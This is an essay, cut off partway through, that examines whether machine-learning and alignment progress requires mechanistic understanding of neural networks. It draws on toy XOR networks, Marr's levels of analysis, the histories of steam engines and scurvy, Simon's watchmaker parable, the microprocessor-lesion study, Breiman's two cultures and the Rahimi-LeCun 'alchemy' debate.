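# Does progress in alignment and machine learning depend on first understanding neural networks from the inside?

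## The claim and what understanding a neural network could mean

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers. Neural networks run chatbots, image recognition and most other recent artificial intelligence, but the people who build them mostly cannot say how a finished network produces its answers. Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Some hold that work on any complex system stalls until people understand its components, and that the system becomes manageable once they do. Others expect the field to progress without that understanding, through trial and error, mathematical theory or coarser descriptions of a network.

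The adjustable numbers are the network's weights. Each weight belongs to a connection between simple units, or neurons, which developers arrange in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function. A common choice is relu(z), which equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. The units' outputs for a particular network input are called activations. The weights stay fixed after training, while the activations change with the input.

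Training sets the weights. Developers choose a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on example data. For a language model, the loss is high when the model gave little probability to the word that came next. An algorithm then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this an enormous number of times. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Programmers fix the number of layers and units, the connections, the loss and the learning algorithm in advance, but the structure that produces the network's behavior emerges only during training, as Kästner and Crook (2024) point out in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*.

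*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes generalisation as using regularities in the training data to solve a task on unseen data. A network can generalise well and still do something its developers did not want. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend, including in situations outside its training. A low loss does not establish alignment, because the loss measures only what the developers managed to express as a number, and only on the examples used to compute it.

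Mechanistic interpretability is research that explains a trained network by finding the internal parts and steps that produce its behaviour. These parts are usually features (patterns of activity that represent some property of the input or the computation) and circuits (sets of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation).

### The argument in four premises

The case for understanding networks before anything else runs roughly as follows.

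1. A neural network is a complex system: it has many interacting parts, and its overall behaviour is hard to derive from the parts taken singly.
2. Interventions on a complex system are unreliable as long as nobody understands its components.
3. People can come to understand the components of a neural network.
4. Once they do, the whole becomes tractable, so that they can predict its behaviour and change it on purpose.

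If all four hold, progress depends on understanding the components. The argument requires grounded understanding, an account based on what the components do that researchers have tested by experiment and can use to predict behaviour. A feeling of insight is not enough. Thompson, in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, quotes the philosopher Carl Craver's warning that "the pleasure of understanding is often indistinguishable from the pleasure of misunderstanding".

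Hardly anyone disputes that neural networks are complex systems. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* describes such systems as having "countless weak nonlinear connections between huge numbers of components", and uses this complexity to argue against mechanistic interpretability as a whole.

The premise that blind intervention is unreliable is more contentious. The startup Goodfire says training usually resembles an open-loop controller, which acts without checking the result as it goes, like a heater on a timer instead of a thermostat. But training does respond to the loss at every step, so the premise must be that losses and other measurements of output give too little feedback about whatever the developers failed to measure.

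Kästner and Crook support this claim by arguing that exhaustive testing is usually infeasible because there are too many possible inputs. Even a black-and-white picture of ten by ten pixels has 2<sup>100</sup> versions, about 10<sup>30</sup>. Their example is CLIP, a model that learned to match images with text from the internet. When researchers stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Kästner and Crook argue that ordinary reliability testing would not have predicted this mistake. But CLIP turned out to contain neurons that respond to both pictures and written words, which makes the mistake easy to explain and to predict for other labels. The example shows well how an internal explanation can cover a whole class of inputs. It is weaker evidence that only an internal explanation could have exposed the flaw, since anyone who thought to try a labelled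 apple would have found it too.

The idea that people can understand the components at all is still a conjecture. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call it the Principle of Explanatory Optimism and argue that mechanistic interpretability is intractable if it is false. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay from Stanford, argues for optimism on the grounds that networks are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built. This is only half right, because people designed the architecture and the training procedure but not the solution that training found. The better reason for optimism is that researchers can read every activation exactly, alter any of them and repeat any experiment perfectly. Few natural sciences come close to that level of access.

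Estimates of how much researchers already understand differ widely. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that roughly 90% of neuron poles (the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activity) have one main job. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals, according to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Both could be true, because researchers can know what makes a neuron respond without knowing how millions of neurons combine to produce an answer.

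That gap is also the problem with the last premise. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) takes a definition from the philosophy of science, in which a mechanism is a set of entities and activities organised to produce a phenomenon. A parts list leaves out the organisation. How hard the organisation is to recover depends partly on whether a network is nearly decomposable, meaning that its parts interact strongly within groups and only weakly between them.

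### Four versions of the claim

"Progress" can mean several things, and the argument fares differently with each.

Applied to capability, the claim is that developers cannot make models more capable without understanding them. Recent history is evidence against this. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) recounts how the breakthroughs behind large language models came from increasing the size and training data of generic networks. Developers do not understand the systems they built this way. The claim about capability is now defensible only as a forecast that this method will stop producing better models.

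Another version of the claim, about alignment, is that developers cannot make models behave better without understanding them. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger, writing as evhub (2025), judged most current language models "pretty well aligned", though nobody then had anything like a full account of how one works. If that judgement is right, models can come to behave fairly well without such an account. Hubinger was still very worried about future models.

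The worry makes sense because a model can behave well without giving people grounds to expect that it will continue to. The trust version of the claim says that only understanding can supply those grounds. This is appealing because testing can leave a lot of risk. Suppose a developer tries a model on a million inputs, drawn at random from the kind it will meet in use, and sees no catastrophic failures. The developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about three in a million. If the model answers a billion queries a day, that still allows nearly three thousand catastrophic failures a day, and this assumes that the test inputs resemble the later ones.

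The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research group that works on this problem mathematically, wants to get around the limit. Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, describes a pipeline that ARC hopes to build. It would detect structure as training adds it to the model, use that structure to estimate the probability of catastrophic failure, and then train the model to lower the estimate. Developers could estimate the risk without first seeing a failure in a sample. This plan complicates the trust version, because an estimating algorithm could use the structure without any person understanding it.

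The weakest version of the claim is only that understanding neural networks helps, and few people would deny that it helps somewhere. The remaining question is whether it helps enough to be worth the effort. Kästner and Crook concede that mechanistic work may take far more time and labour than narrower ways of explaining a model. The benefits also need to be shown. Barez and colleagues built their survey around the question of whether understanding models makes them safer, and they call it unclear whether current mechanistic approaches are adequate for the failures that other methods miss.

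What each version implies also depends on when understanding is needed. If it must come first, researchers should hold off on building stronger systems until they have it, but if it must only come eventually, they can continue by trial and error for now. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared AI to a bus that nobody can slow down but that people can try to steer. On that view, work on AI continues, and researchers have a limited time to understand it.

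People also disagree about how much understanding is enough. Nobody can hold billions of weights in mind, so any usable account has to compress the network; the neuroscientists Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording, whose view Thompson discusses, suggest something that would fit in a textbook. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes a recent split in mechanistic interpretability between an ambitious camp that wants a full explanatory theory and a pragmatic camp that wants targeted interventions. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* says it has no watertight definition of full understanding, but proposes ways to measure progress towards it. One is to replace a network's real activations with those predicted by a human-readable explanation and see whether performance drops. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced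 that their team at Google DeepMind had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving chosen problems directly. A partial account may be enough to detect one known kind of failure, but it helps much less in ruling out unknown kinds, so the trust version of the claim requires more understanding than the alignment version does.

### Levels of description

The argument leaves open how small the components should be. The neuroscientist David Marr argued in 1982 that fully understanding an information-processing system requires three levels of analysis. One of his examples was a cash register.

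| Level | Question | Cash register | Language model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computational | What problem does the system solve? | Adding prices, in any order | Predicting the next piece of text |
| Algorithmic | By what steps and representations? | Adding digit by digit and carrying | Whatever procedure training found |
| Implementation | What carries out the steps? | Gears or transistors | Weights and units, running on chips |

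Knowledge at the computational level can yield predictions about a system without an examination of its internals. In a case reported by Ku and colleagues, the prediction is that a system trained to predict text should do better when the right answer is a probable piece of text, even on tasks where probability ought to be irrelevant. When researchers asked GPT-4, a model from 2023, to count the letters in a list, its accuracy was 97% when the answer was 30 and 17% when it was 29, presumably because people write the number 30 more often. When GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher, it got 51% right if the hidden sentence was a likely one and 13% if it was an unlikely string of words. The prediction rests on the training objective alone, and it does not identify which steps inside GPT-4 go wrong or how to repair them.

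Researchers also sometimes talk past each other because they assign different things to the same one of Marr's levels. Ayonrinde and Jaburi place the matrix multiplications and the hardware at the implementation level, and conclude that people know essentially everything about that level but don't know the algorithm. Ku and colleagues place neurons and circuits at the implementation level, where a great deal is still unknown. Similarly, analysts had published conflicting accounts of how small trained networks do modular addition (adding as on a clock face). *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) traces much of the confusion to mixing levels, and finds that the different circuits implement one abstract solution.

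Critics of mechanistic interpretability often compare it with other sciences. As AI Frontiers observes, meteorologists do not track every molecule in the air. Biologists do not begin with subatomic particles, and few psychologists explain a person's behaviour neuron by neuron. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), early cognitive scientists similarly thought neuroscience was premature as long as nobody knew which algorithms the neurons implemented, though they also rejected behaviourism, the study of behaviour alone, as insufficient.

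I take this to be an argument about which components to study.

Williams and colleagues answer that mechanisms nest inside one another. A neuron's firing is a single step in one explanation, while a finer explanation breaks it down into ion channels opening and closing. No single level is the mechanistic one. A meteorologist could then treat a weather front as a component, and someone studying a network could do the same with a group of thousands of neurons. The comparison is a reason against starting from single weights, but it leaves open whether starting from larger components would work.

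### Two networks that compute exclusive-or

A small example shows what is at stake between the levels. Exclusive-or is the rule that gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Here are two networks, each with two hidden units:

- Network A computes relu(x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub>) − 2·relu(x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub> − 1).
- Network B computes relu(x<sub>1</sub> − x<sub>2</sub>) + relu(x<sub>2</sub> − x<sub>1</sub>).

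For the input (1, 1), A gives relu(2) − 2·relu(1) = 2 − 2 = 0, and B gives relu(0) + relu(0) = 0. The other rows work the same way.

| Input (x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>2</sub>) | Network A | Network B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0 |
| (2, 0) | 0 | 2 |

Both networks give the correct output on all four binary inputs. If those four inputs were the training data, both networks would have zero loss, and only tests on other inputs, where their outputs differ, could tell them apart.

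The formulas above contain every weight, but they do not explain what the networks do. An explanation of A is that it adds the inputs and responds most strongly when the total is 1. An explanation of B is that it measures how far apart the inputs are. Both explanations predict behaviour on untested inputs. A must give the same output for (0.5, 0.5) as for (1, 0), because the totals are equal, and B must give 0 whenever the inputs match. Anyone can work out such an explanation from the weights of a network with two hidden units in a minute or two, but nobody knows how to do this in general for a network with billions of weights.

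Suppose the developers wanted an alarm that goes off when two sensors disagree. B does this, but A also sounds the alarm when both sensors read 0.5, a small alignment failure that the original tests missed. A black-box method, which uses only inputs and outputs, would catch the fault if someone tried (0.5, 0.5). A white-box method, which uses weights or activations, can tell the networks apart using only the four original inputs. If the second hidden unit is forced to 0, A goes wrong only on (1, 1), where it gives 2, while B goes wrong only on (0, 1), where it gives 0. Researchers use interventions like this to test faithfulness, the match between a proposed explanation and what the network actually computes.

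Even a single network can support rival explanations. On binary inputs, A's first hidden unit is active when at least one input is 1, and its second when both are, so one could describe A as two logic gates, "at least one" and "not both". That description fits all four binary inputs but fails at (2, 0), where the second unit is active although one input is 0. The description of A as an adder still holds there.

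Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for this kind of ambiguity systematically. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute exclusive-or, which was small enough for them to enumerate its possible circuits. Many circuits reproduced the behaviour perfectly by themselves, and what a given circuit's units computed could be validly interpreted in several ways. They also started from two candidate algorithms. For each one, they changed an intermediate value in the algorithm, made the matching change in the network, and checked whether the outputs still agreed. Both algorithms passed this test perfectly, each at several places in the network.

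This result seems to conflict with the view of Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who argue that a network has one ideal explanation, which a faithful account must match step by step and not only in its outputs. The two positions are compatible if a unique explanation exists but current tests are too weak to identify it. However, the experiments used tiny networks, and it is unclear whether larger ones allow more rival explanations or fewer. Méloux and colleagues discuss stricter criteria as one response. They also raise the possibility of dropping the requirement that an explanation be unique, and accepting any explanation that lets people predict and control the network.

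## How older sciences fared with complex systems they did not understand, 1747 to 2017

People have often learned to predict and control a system well before they could explain it, and both sides in the dispute over neural networks cite such cases. The history of the steam engine seems to support trial and error, while the history of scurvy seems to show how that method can fail.

### Steam engines

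Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 pumped water out of mines. It filled a cylinder with steam, then sprayed in cold water to condense the steam, so that air pressure drove the piston down. In the 1770s John Smeaton greatly improved such engines by experimenting on a small one, changing one setting at a time. James Watt patented a separate condenser in 1769, and engineers in Cornwall later turned to high-pressure steam and published monthly figures on how much water each engine raised per bushel of coal. By rough modern estimates, Newcomen's engines turned under 1% of the coal's energy into useful work, and the best Cornish engines turned nearly 10%. Sadi Carnot published the founding work of thermodynamics only in 1824, and Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson put the theory on a sound footing in about 1850.

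So engineers got a long way without the theory, but they did know something about how their engines worked. Watt measured the steam consumption of a model Newcomen engine and found that most of the steam went into reheating the cylinder after the spray had cooled it. The separate condenser followed directly from identifying this fault in one component.

Thermodynamics, when it came, described engines without describing their parts. Carnot showed that an engine's best possible efficiency depends only on the temperatures between which it works, whether or not it uses steam. In modern form the limit is 1 − T<sub>cold</sub>/T<sub>hot</sub>, with temperatures in kelvin. An engine with steam at 100 °C and a condenser at 40 °C can turn at most 1 − 313/373 = 16% of the heat into work. With steam at 150 °C the limit is 26%, which explains why high-pressure steam was worth using. Carnot reached his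 result even though he wrongly believed that heat was a fluid that engines do not use up. The case therefore supports coarse mathematical theory about as well as it supports trial and error.

The steam engine example also concerns capability much more than safety. High-pressure boilers kept exploding throughout the nineteenth century. Owners could measure an engine's coal consumption every month, but they knew much less about how close its boiler was to bursting.

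### Scurvy

Scurvy comes from a lack of vitamin C. It rots the gums, weakens the legs and eventually kills. Sailors knew early on that citrus fruit helped. In 1600, four English ships left for the East. Scurvy killed 105 men on three of them, while the crew of the fourth, who took lemon juice every day, stayed healthy (Chick, 1953, *Early Investigations of Scurvy and the Antiscorbutic Vitamin*). In 1734, the physician John Bachstrom correctly explained that the disease came from going without fresh vegetable food.

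In May 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind took twelve sailors with scurvy, gave them the same quarters and basic diet, and divided them into six pairs. The pairs received cider, dilute sulphuric acid, vinegar, sea water, a medicinal paste containing garlic and mustard seed, or two oranges and a lemon a day. The fruit ran out after six days. By then one of the two men eating it was fit for duty, and the other recovered so well that Lind made him nurse to the rest. Some historians suspect that Lind invented the trial, because the patients do not appear on the ship's sick list, according to the James Lind Library's *Who was James Lind?*

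Lind thought of scurvy as a disease of faulty digestion, as *James Lind's Treatise of the Scurvy (1753)* (2002) argues. He blamed it mainly on damp air and did not conclude that sailors lacked something in fruit. Bachstrom had correctly blamed a lack of fresh vegetables, but Lind had sensible objections, which Hemilä (2022) sets out in *A brief history of vitamin C and its deficiency, scurvy*. Besieged towns in antiquity had held out for months without vegetables, and no ancient writer described scurvy among them. Many people in the Scottish Highlands also ate no greens for half the year and rarely fell ill.

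The wrong theory had practical consequences. Fresh fruit spoils at sea, so Lind recommended heating the juice for hours until it thickened into a syrup, which he said would keep for years. In *James Lind and the Cure of Scurvy*, Hughes followed the recipe and found that half the vitamin C was lost during preparation and only 13% remained after 28 days in storage. Lind also recommended bottled gooseberries, which had no vitamin C left after five weeks in Hughes's test. Lind seems to have thought that such foods worked by correcting the effects of a hard, dry diet, which gave him no reason to expect that heat would ruin them.

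Captain James Cook lost nobody to scurvy on his voyage of 1772 to 1775, but he had used fresh greens, sauerkraut, malt and citrus syrup together, so nobody could tell which had worked. John Pringle, the president of the Royal Society, favoured malt. Hemilä argues that this uncertainty delayed the discovery of the real cure.

The Royal Navy introduced a daily ration of lemon juice in 1795. Chick reports that the naval hospital at Haslar admitted 1,457 scurvy patients in 1780 and two in total from 1806 to 1810. The Navy had nearly eliminated the disease without knowing why the juice worked.

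The Navy lost its cure for scurvy in the second half of the nineteenth century, when it switched from lemons to West Indian limes. Sailors called the juice of both fruits "lime juice". *The relative content of antiscorbutic principle in limes and lemons* (1918) reports that fresh lime juice has about a quarter of the potency of lemon juice, and that preserved lime juice was useless in experiments. Limes would have seemed a good substitute to anyone who thought the acid cured scurvy. Lind's trial already counted against that idea, since vinegar and sulphuric acid had done much less for his patients than fruit. The mistake also took time to become apparent, because symptoms can take four to eight months to appear on a deficient diet and steamships were making voyages shorter.

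The crew of the *Investigator*, which sailed for the Arctic in 1850 with lemon juice, stayed almost free of scurvy for two years. George Nares's expedition of 1875 carried plenty of lime juice, but its men were suffering severely from scurvy by the end of their first Arctic winter. An Admiralty commission investigated the outbreak and, in Chick's account, reached no satisfactory conclusion. Anyone who believed that Nares's men had taken the proven cure had good reason to doubt it. *The understanding of scurvy during the heroic age of Antarctic exploration* (2011) describes how, by the end of the century, some doctors blamed a poison in tinned food and others still blamed dirt, damp or acid in the blood.

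Progress on scurvy came from a better test. In 1907 Axel Holst and Theodor Frølich produced the disease in guinea pigs, which are among the few mammals that cannot make their own vitamin C. During the First World War, researchers at the Lister Institute in London used the same method to find the smallest daily dose of each food that protected an animal. A guinea pig needed about 1.5 grams of raw cabbage or about 20 millilitres of carrot juice. In 1918 such tests showed that limes gave weak protection against scurvy, ten years before Albert Szent-Györgyi isolated vitamin C.

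This is good evidence for the trust version of the claim. The Navy had excellent results but no grounds for expecting them to continue once the fruit, the storage or the length of the voyage changed. A fairly coarse understanding would have been enough, though. The Navy could have managed without knowing the molecule or what it does in the body, as long as it knew that fresh plants contain a fragile substance in varying amounts and had a way to measure it.

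The story also shows that waiting for an explanation can do harm. The James Lind Library describes Lind as reluctant to use or clearly recommend treatments whose mechanism he didn't understand, and the lemon ration came 48 years after his trial. The position paper *Stop Demanding Mechanistic Understanding of AI That We Have Never Achieved for Ourselves* makes a similar point about present-day medicine, where doctors prescribe lithium and give anaesthetics without fully understanding how either works. But an anaesthetist watches the patient from minute to minute and can change the dose, whereas a ship's surgeon with useless lime juice might learn of the problem months from land. Acting without an explanation is much safer when failures show up quickly and someone can still correct them.

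### When parts can be studied separately

Scurvy came from the lack of a single ingredient, but many problems have no single cause. *Science and Complexity*, a 1948 paper by the mathematician Warren Weaver, distinguishes three kinds of problem. The motion of one or two billiard balls is a problem of simplicity, because a few equations describe their paths. The motion of millions of balls is a problem of disorganised complexity. Nobody can follow each ball, but averages, such as how many hit a cushion every second, are easy to work out because individual irregularities cancel. Problems of organised complexity, such as what makes an evening primrose open when it does, involve many factors interacting in a definite arrangement. Averaging fails on these problems because it discards that arrangement.

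Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research, argued in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) that many complex systems can still be divided into manageable parts. He imagined two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Customers keep telephoning, and an unfinished assembly falls apart whenever its maker puts it down to answer. Tempus builds each watch in one go. Hora makes stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger one, and ten of the larger ones into a watch, for a total of 100 + 10 + 1 = 111 short jobs.

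Suppose a watchmaker has a 1 in 100 chance of being interrupted each time he adds a part, and an interruption makes him start the assembly again. Let E<sub>n</sub> be the average number of parts he must add to finish an assembly of n parts. He has to complete n − 1 parts and add one more, and one time in a hundred that last addition sends him back to the start, so E<sub>n</sub> = E<sub>n−1</sub> + 1 + 0.01·E<sub>n</sub>, which gives E<sub>n</sub> = (0.99<sup>−n</sup> − 1)/0.01.

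| | Tempus | Hora |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assemblies per watch | 1 of 1,000 parts | 111 of 10 parts |
| Chance of finishing an assembly at the first attempt | 0.004% | 90% |
| Average additions per assembly | about 2,316,000 | about 10.6 |
| Average additions per watch | about 2,316,000 | about 1,170 |

Tempus takes nearly 2,000 times as long as Hora. Simon's answer was about 4,000 because he counted an average of five parts for each of Hora's attempts. That average is about right for failed attempts, but nine in ten attempts succeed and use all ten parts.

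The parable gives a reason to expect stable parts in anything that grows by stages and suffers setbacks. It gives less reason to expect them in a neural network, because training adjusts all the weights together. Studying the parts separately also requires the system to be nearly decomposable. Simon's example was a building with thick walls between rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. Temperatures even out quickly between cubicles and slowly between rooms. Someone studying one room can ignore the others over an hour, and over a week needs to know only their average temperatures.

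Exclusive-or is a simple case where studying inputs one at a time fails. If all four combinations of its two inputs are equally likely, the output is 1 half the time whether the first input is 0 or 1. The first input therefore appears to have no effect when studied alone, and so does the second, yet together they completely determine the output.

The physicist Philip Anderson raised a different difficulty in *More Is Different* (1972). He accepted that everything obeys the laws of its smallest parts but denied that people can work out from those laws how large systems behave. Superconductivity is an example. Physicists had known since 1911 that some metals lose all electrical resistance when cold enough, and by the late 1920s they had the quantum mechanics of electrons. John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer did not explain the effect until 1957, when they showed that electrons form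 pairs and that the pairs move collectively. Anderson's argument leaves room for explanations that refer to parts, since the 1957 theory is about electrons, but physicists had lacked the idea of what the electrons do together.

### The radio and the microprocessor

Lazebnik, a biologist who studied how cells kill themselves, came to suspect that something was wrong with his field's approach to complexity. The field was publishing about 10,000 papers a year, and the more facts it gathered, the less anyone seemed to understand. In *Can a Biologist Fix a Radio?* (2002), he imagined biologists applying their usual methods to a broken transistor radio with about a hundred components. They would sort the components by shape and colour, then remove them one at a time from working radios. One researcher would find that the music stops without a long extendable metal object and name it the Most Important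 Component. Another would find radios that work without it but need a graphite object instead. A long controversy would follow, until somebody noticed the switch that selects between the two.

All this work would let the biologists replace a visibly burnt-out part, but it would not help them fix a radio with several adjustable components out of tune, because the fault would not show in how the components looked or what they connected to. A repairman could fix that radio, and Lazebnik put the difference down to language. A circuit diagram gives the quantities that matter, such as the capacitance of each capacitor, and an engineer can recognise an amplifier in the diagram of an unfamiliar device. The biologists in the story knew a lot about the components but had no quantitative account of how they worked together.

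Lazebnik's radio was a thought experiment, but *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) describes a real experiment on the MOS 6502, a chip from early Apple and Atari machines. Another team had photographed the chip, traced the connections between its 3,510 transistors and built a simulation accurate enough to run old video games. Jonas and Kording treated the chip as a brain and three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as its behaviours. They could record every transistor perfectly, and they already knew the correct explanation of how the chip worked. It fetches an instruction, decodes it and then carries it out, for example by adding two stored numbers. Its transistors form logic gates, which in turn form the circuits that add.

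In the lesion experiment, which imitates the study of brain damage, they forced one transistor at a time to stay on and checked whether each game still drew its first frame.

| Games that failed to start | Transistors | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All three | 1,560 | 44% |
| Two | 200 | 6% |
| One | 186 | 5% |
| None | 1,564 | 45% |

Jonas and Kording call the finding that some of the 186 are Donkey Kong transistors "grossly misleading", because the transistors carry out simple functions such as addition and have nothing to do with any particular game. Lesioning one transistor at a time also misses those that can stand in for each other. Testing every pair would take about 6.2 million lesions per game, and every set of three about 7.2 billion.

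Other standard methods did a little better. Some transistors responded strongly to the brightness of the latest pixel, although they didn't directly set it. A method for tracing influence between regions correctly found that the registers, which store numbers, affect the accumulator, which holds results, but it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. A method that compresses all the activity into six patterns picked up the chip's clock and its signal for reading and writing memory. None of the methods recovered the hierarchy from transistors to gates to adders.

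Engineers understand this chip through its components, and Jonas and Kording used that understanding to judge that the neuroscientists' methods had failed. The study is therefore hard to read as a case against explaining systems by their components, though it is sometimes read that way. Jonas and Kording concluded that neuroscientists would not understand a processor "given the approaches they are currently taking". They suggested experiments that isolate one computation, for example by controlling the exact code the chip runs during a lesion. They also wanted analyses that look for hierarchy, and better theories, since someone who already suspects that a chip contains adders can look for them. Similarly, switching off one hidden unit in the two exclusive-or networks described earlier was informative because each network already had a worked-out explanation that predicted what would happen.

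The study does count against the hope that complete data will be enough. Jonas and Kording had the chip's full wiring and every signal, which is close to what researchers have for a neural network, and standard analysis still did not explain how the chip worked. The choice of component mattered too. A single transistor is too small to reveal an adder, and even the whole chip is the wrong thing to study to learn the rules of Donkey Kong, because they are in the program it runs.

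The experiment cannot show whether better methods would succeed on a system that nobody designed. People understand the 6502 because its designers built it from adders and registers and left a vocabulary for describing it. The brain evolved, so no designer left a vocabulary for it. Jonas and Kording suggested that if the brain learns in a similar way to artificial networks, the difficulty of understanding those networks may be a warning that the brain will be hard to understand too.

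## Machine learning advances by trial and error, from 2012

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton used a neural network to win a leading photograph-recognition contest by a wide margin. Within a few years most of the field had switched to such networks, though nobody could explain in detail how they recognised anything. Progress then sped up, when it should have slowed if developers had to understand networks to improve them. Researchers began to argue about whether improving networks without understanding them was a respectable way to make progress.

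### Breiman's two cultures

Statisticians had already argued over a version of this question. In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) divided his profession into two cultures. Most statisticians assumed that a familiar type of formula, plus random noise, had produced their data. They estimated the numbers in the formula, checked that it fitted, and used it to draw conclusions about the world. A minority, which included Breiman and which he put at 2%, treated the process behind the data as unknown and looked for any procedure that predicted well on data they had held back for testing.

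Breiman had come to this view as a consultant. In the 1970s the US Environmental Protection Agency wanted to detect chlorine in a compound from its mass spectrum, a record of how heavy the compound's fragments are. Breiman had data on 30,000 compounds and kept 5,000 for testing. Standard formulas were hard to adapt, so he built a decision tree, which sorts cases using a series of yes–no questions. It was right 95% of the time. When he described the method to a friend in academic statistics, the friend first asked, "What's the model for the data?"

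Breiman thought that the formulas gave a false sense of understanding. Someone choosing five explanatory variables out of 30 has about 140,000 possible sets, and many of them usually predict about equally well but lead to different conclusions about which variables matter. Neural networks had the same problem. He once trained a small one 100 times from different random starting weights and found 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error.

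He also found that the most accurate methods were the hardest to understand. A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees, each grown with some randomness. On one letter-recognition test, a single tree got 12.4% wrong and a forest 3.4%. Breiman graded single trees A+ for interpretability and B for prediction, and forests F and A+. His advice was "to go for predictive accuracy first, then try to understand why".

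Understanding did play some part in his own examples, though. The 1,500 candidate questions for the chlorine tree drew on research into how chlorine appears in mass spectra. Breiman also credited mathematical theory with a major advance, the support vector machine, which separates two classes of data by the widest possible margin. Theorems about prediction error led to this method, and in 2001 he reported that it was beating neural networks.

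### The alchemy dispute

By December 2017 the approach of Breiman's minority had taken over machine learning. At NIPS, the field's main conference, the Google researcher Ali Rahimi accepted an award for an old paper written with Benjamin Recht, and said in his speech that machine learning had become alchemy. Alchemists made some real discoveries, but they couldn't explain them and also believed a lot of nonsense. Live Science's *Google AI Expert* quotes Rahimi as writing, "If you're building photo-sharing services, alchemy is fine," but he objected to relying on it for systems that affect health care or public debate.

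In *An Addendum to Alchemy*, Recht (2017) explained that he and Ali Rahimi wanted better experiments more than they wanted mathematics. He thought researchers too often just tried things until a benchmark score went up, and he preferred experiments like those in physics, which isolate one cause at a time. He also complained that researchers adjust a network's design until the usual training algorithm can fit it, so the design and the algorithm come to depend on each other. A better algorithm, which lowers the training error faster, can then do worse on test data. This is a good argument that ignorance can hold back capability, because researchers may throw away real improvements.

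Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then leading AI research at Facebook, called the charge of alchemy insulting and wrong. He argued in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* that inventions almost always come before the theory that explains them. His examples included the steam engine, the telescope and the aeroplane. He wrote that theorists prefer simple phenomena and take up a complicated one only once it has practical importance. Demanding theory first, he warned, could do serious damage. Researchers had dropped neural networks for more than ten years because nobody could prove that training would reach a good solution, even though in practice it often did. They worked instead on methods with proofs, which LeCun compared to looking under a street light for car keys lost somewhere else.

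This is probably the best historical example of a demand for understanding slowing machine learning down. But Breiman's report suggests that researchers also had a practical reason to switch. On a set of handwritten postcodes, a neural network designed for the task got 5.1% wrong, while a support vector machine got 4.1% wrong.

LeCun's reply also missed part of what Rahimi was asking for. Recht wrote that he and Rahimi did not want the field to slow down. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi agreed that alchemical methods speed up research, and complained mainly that newcomers could not learn them. He argued that people like LeCun had built intuitions over many experiments, and that everyone else needed simple experiments and simple theorems to catch up. LeCun doubted that simple theorems about neural networks exist. In the follow-up exchange covered by Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi* (2017), he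 compared the situation to the three-body problem in physics, which has no general formula for the paths of three bodies that attract one another.

Cryptography is a precedent on Rahimi's side, because understanding led to new capabilities in that field. Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), written by a theoretical computer scientist, compares cryptography before Claude Shannon's work of the 1940s to alchemy. Theory later gave cryptographers things that centuries of clever tricks had not, such as a way for two strangers to agree on a secret key over an open line.

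### Batch normalisation

In his speech, Rahimi used batch normalisation as an example of a method that worked very well but that nobody understood. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015) had introduced it in *Batch Normalization* to make training faster.

Training usually handles examples in small groups, or mini-batches. Suppose that a unit in the network produces the values x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>m</sub> for the m examples in a mini-batch. Batch normalisation subtracts their mean μ and divides by their standard deviation:

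x̂<sub>i</sub> = (x<sub>i</sub> − μ) / √(σ² + ε)

Here σ² is the variance, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The method then multiplies each result by one number and adds another, and training adjusts both numbers along with the weights. If the unit produces 3, 3, 7 and 7, the mean is 5 and the standard deviation is 2, so the normalised values are −1, −1, 1 and 1. Multiplying by 2 and adding 5 would restore the original values, so the network can undo the normalisation wherever that lowers the loss. After training, the method uses fixed averages instead of the mini-batch's mean and variance, so the answer for one picture does not depend on the other pictures processed with it.

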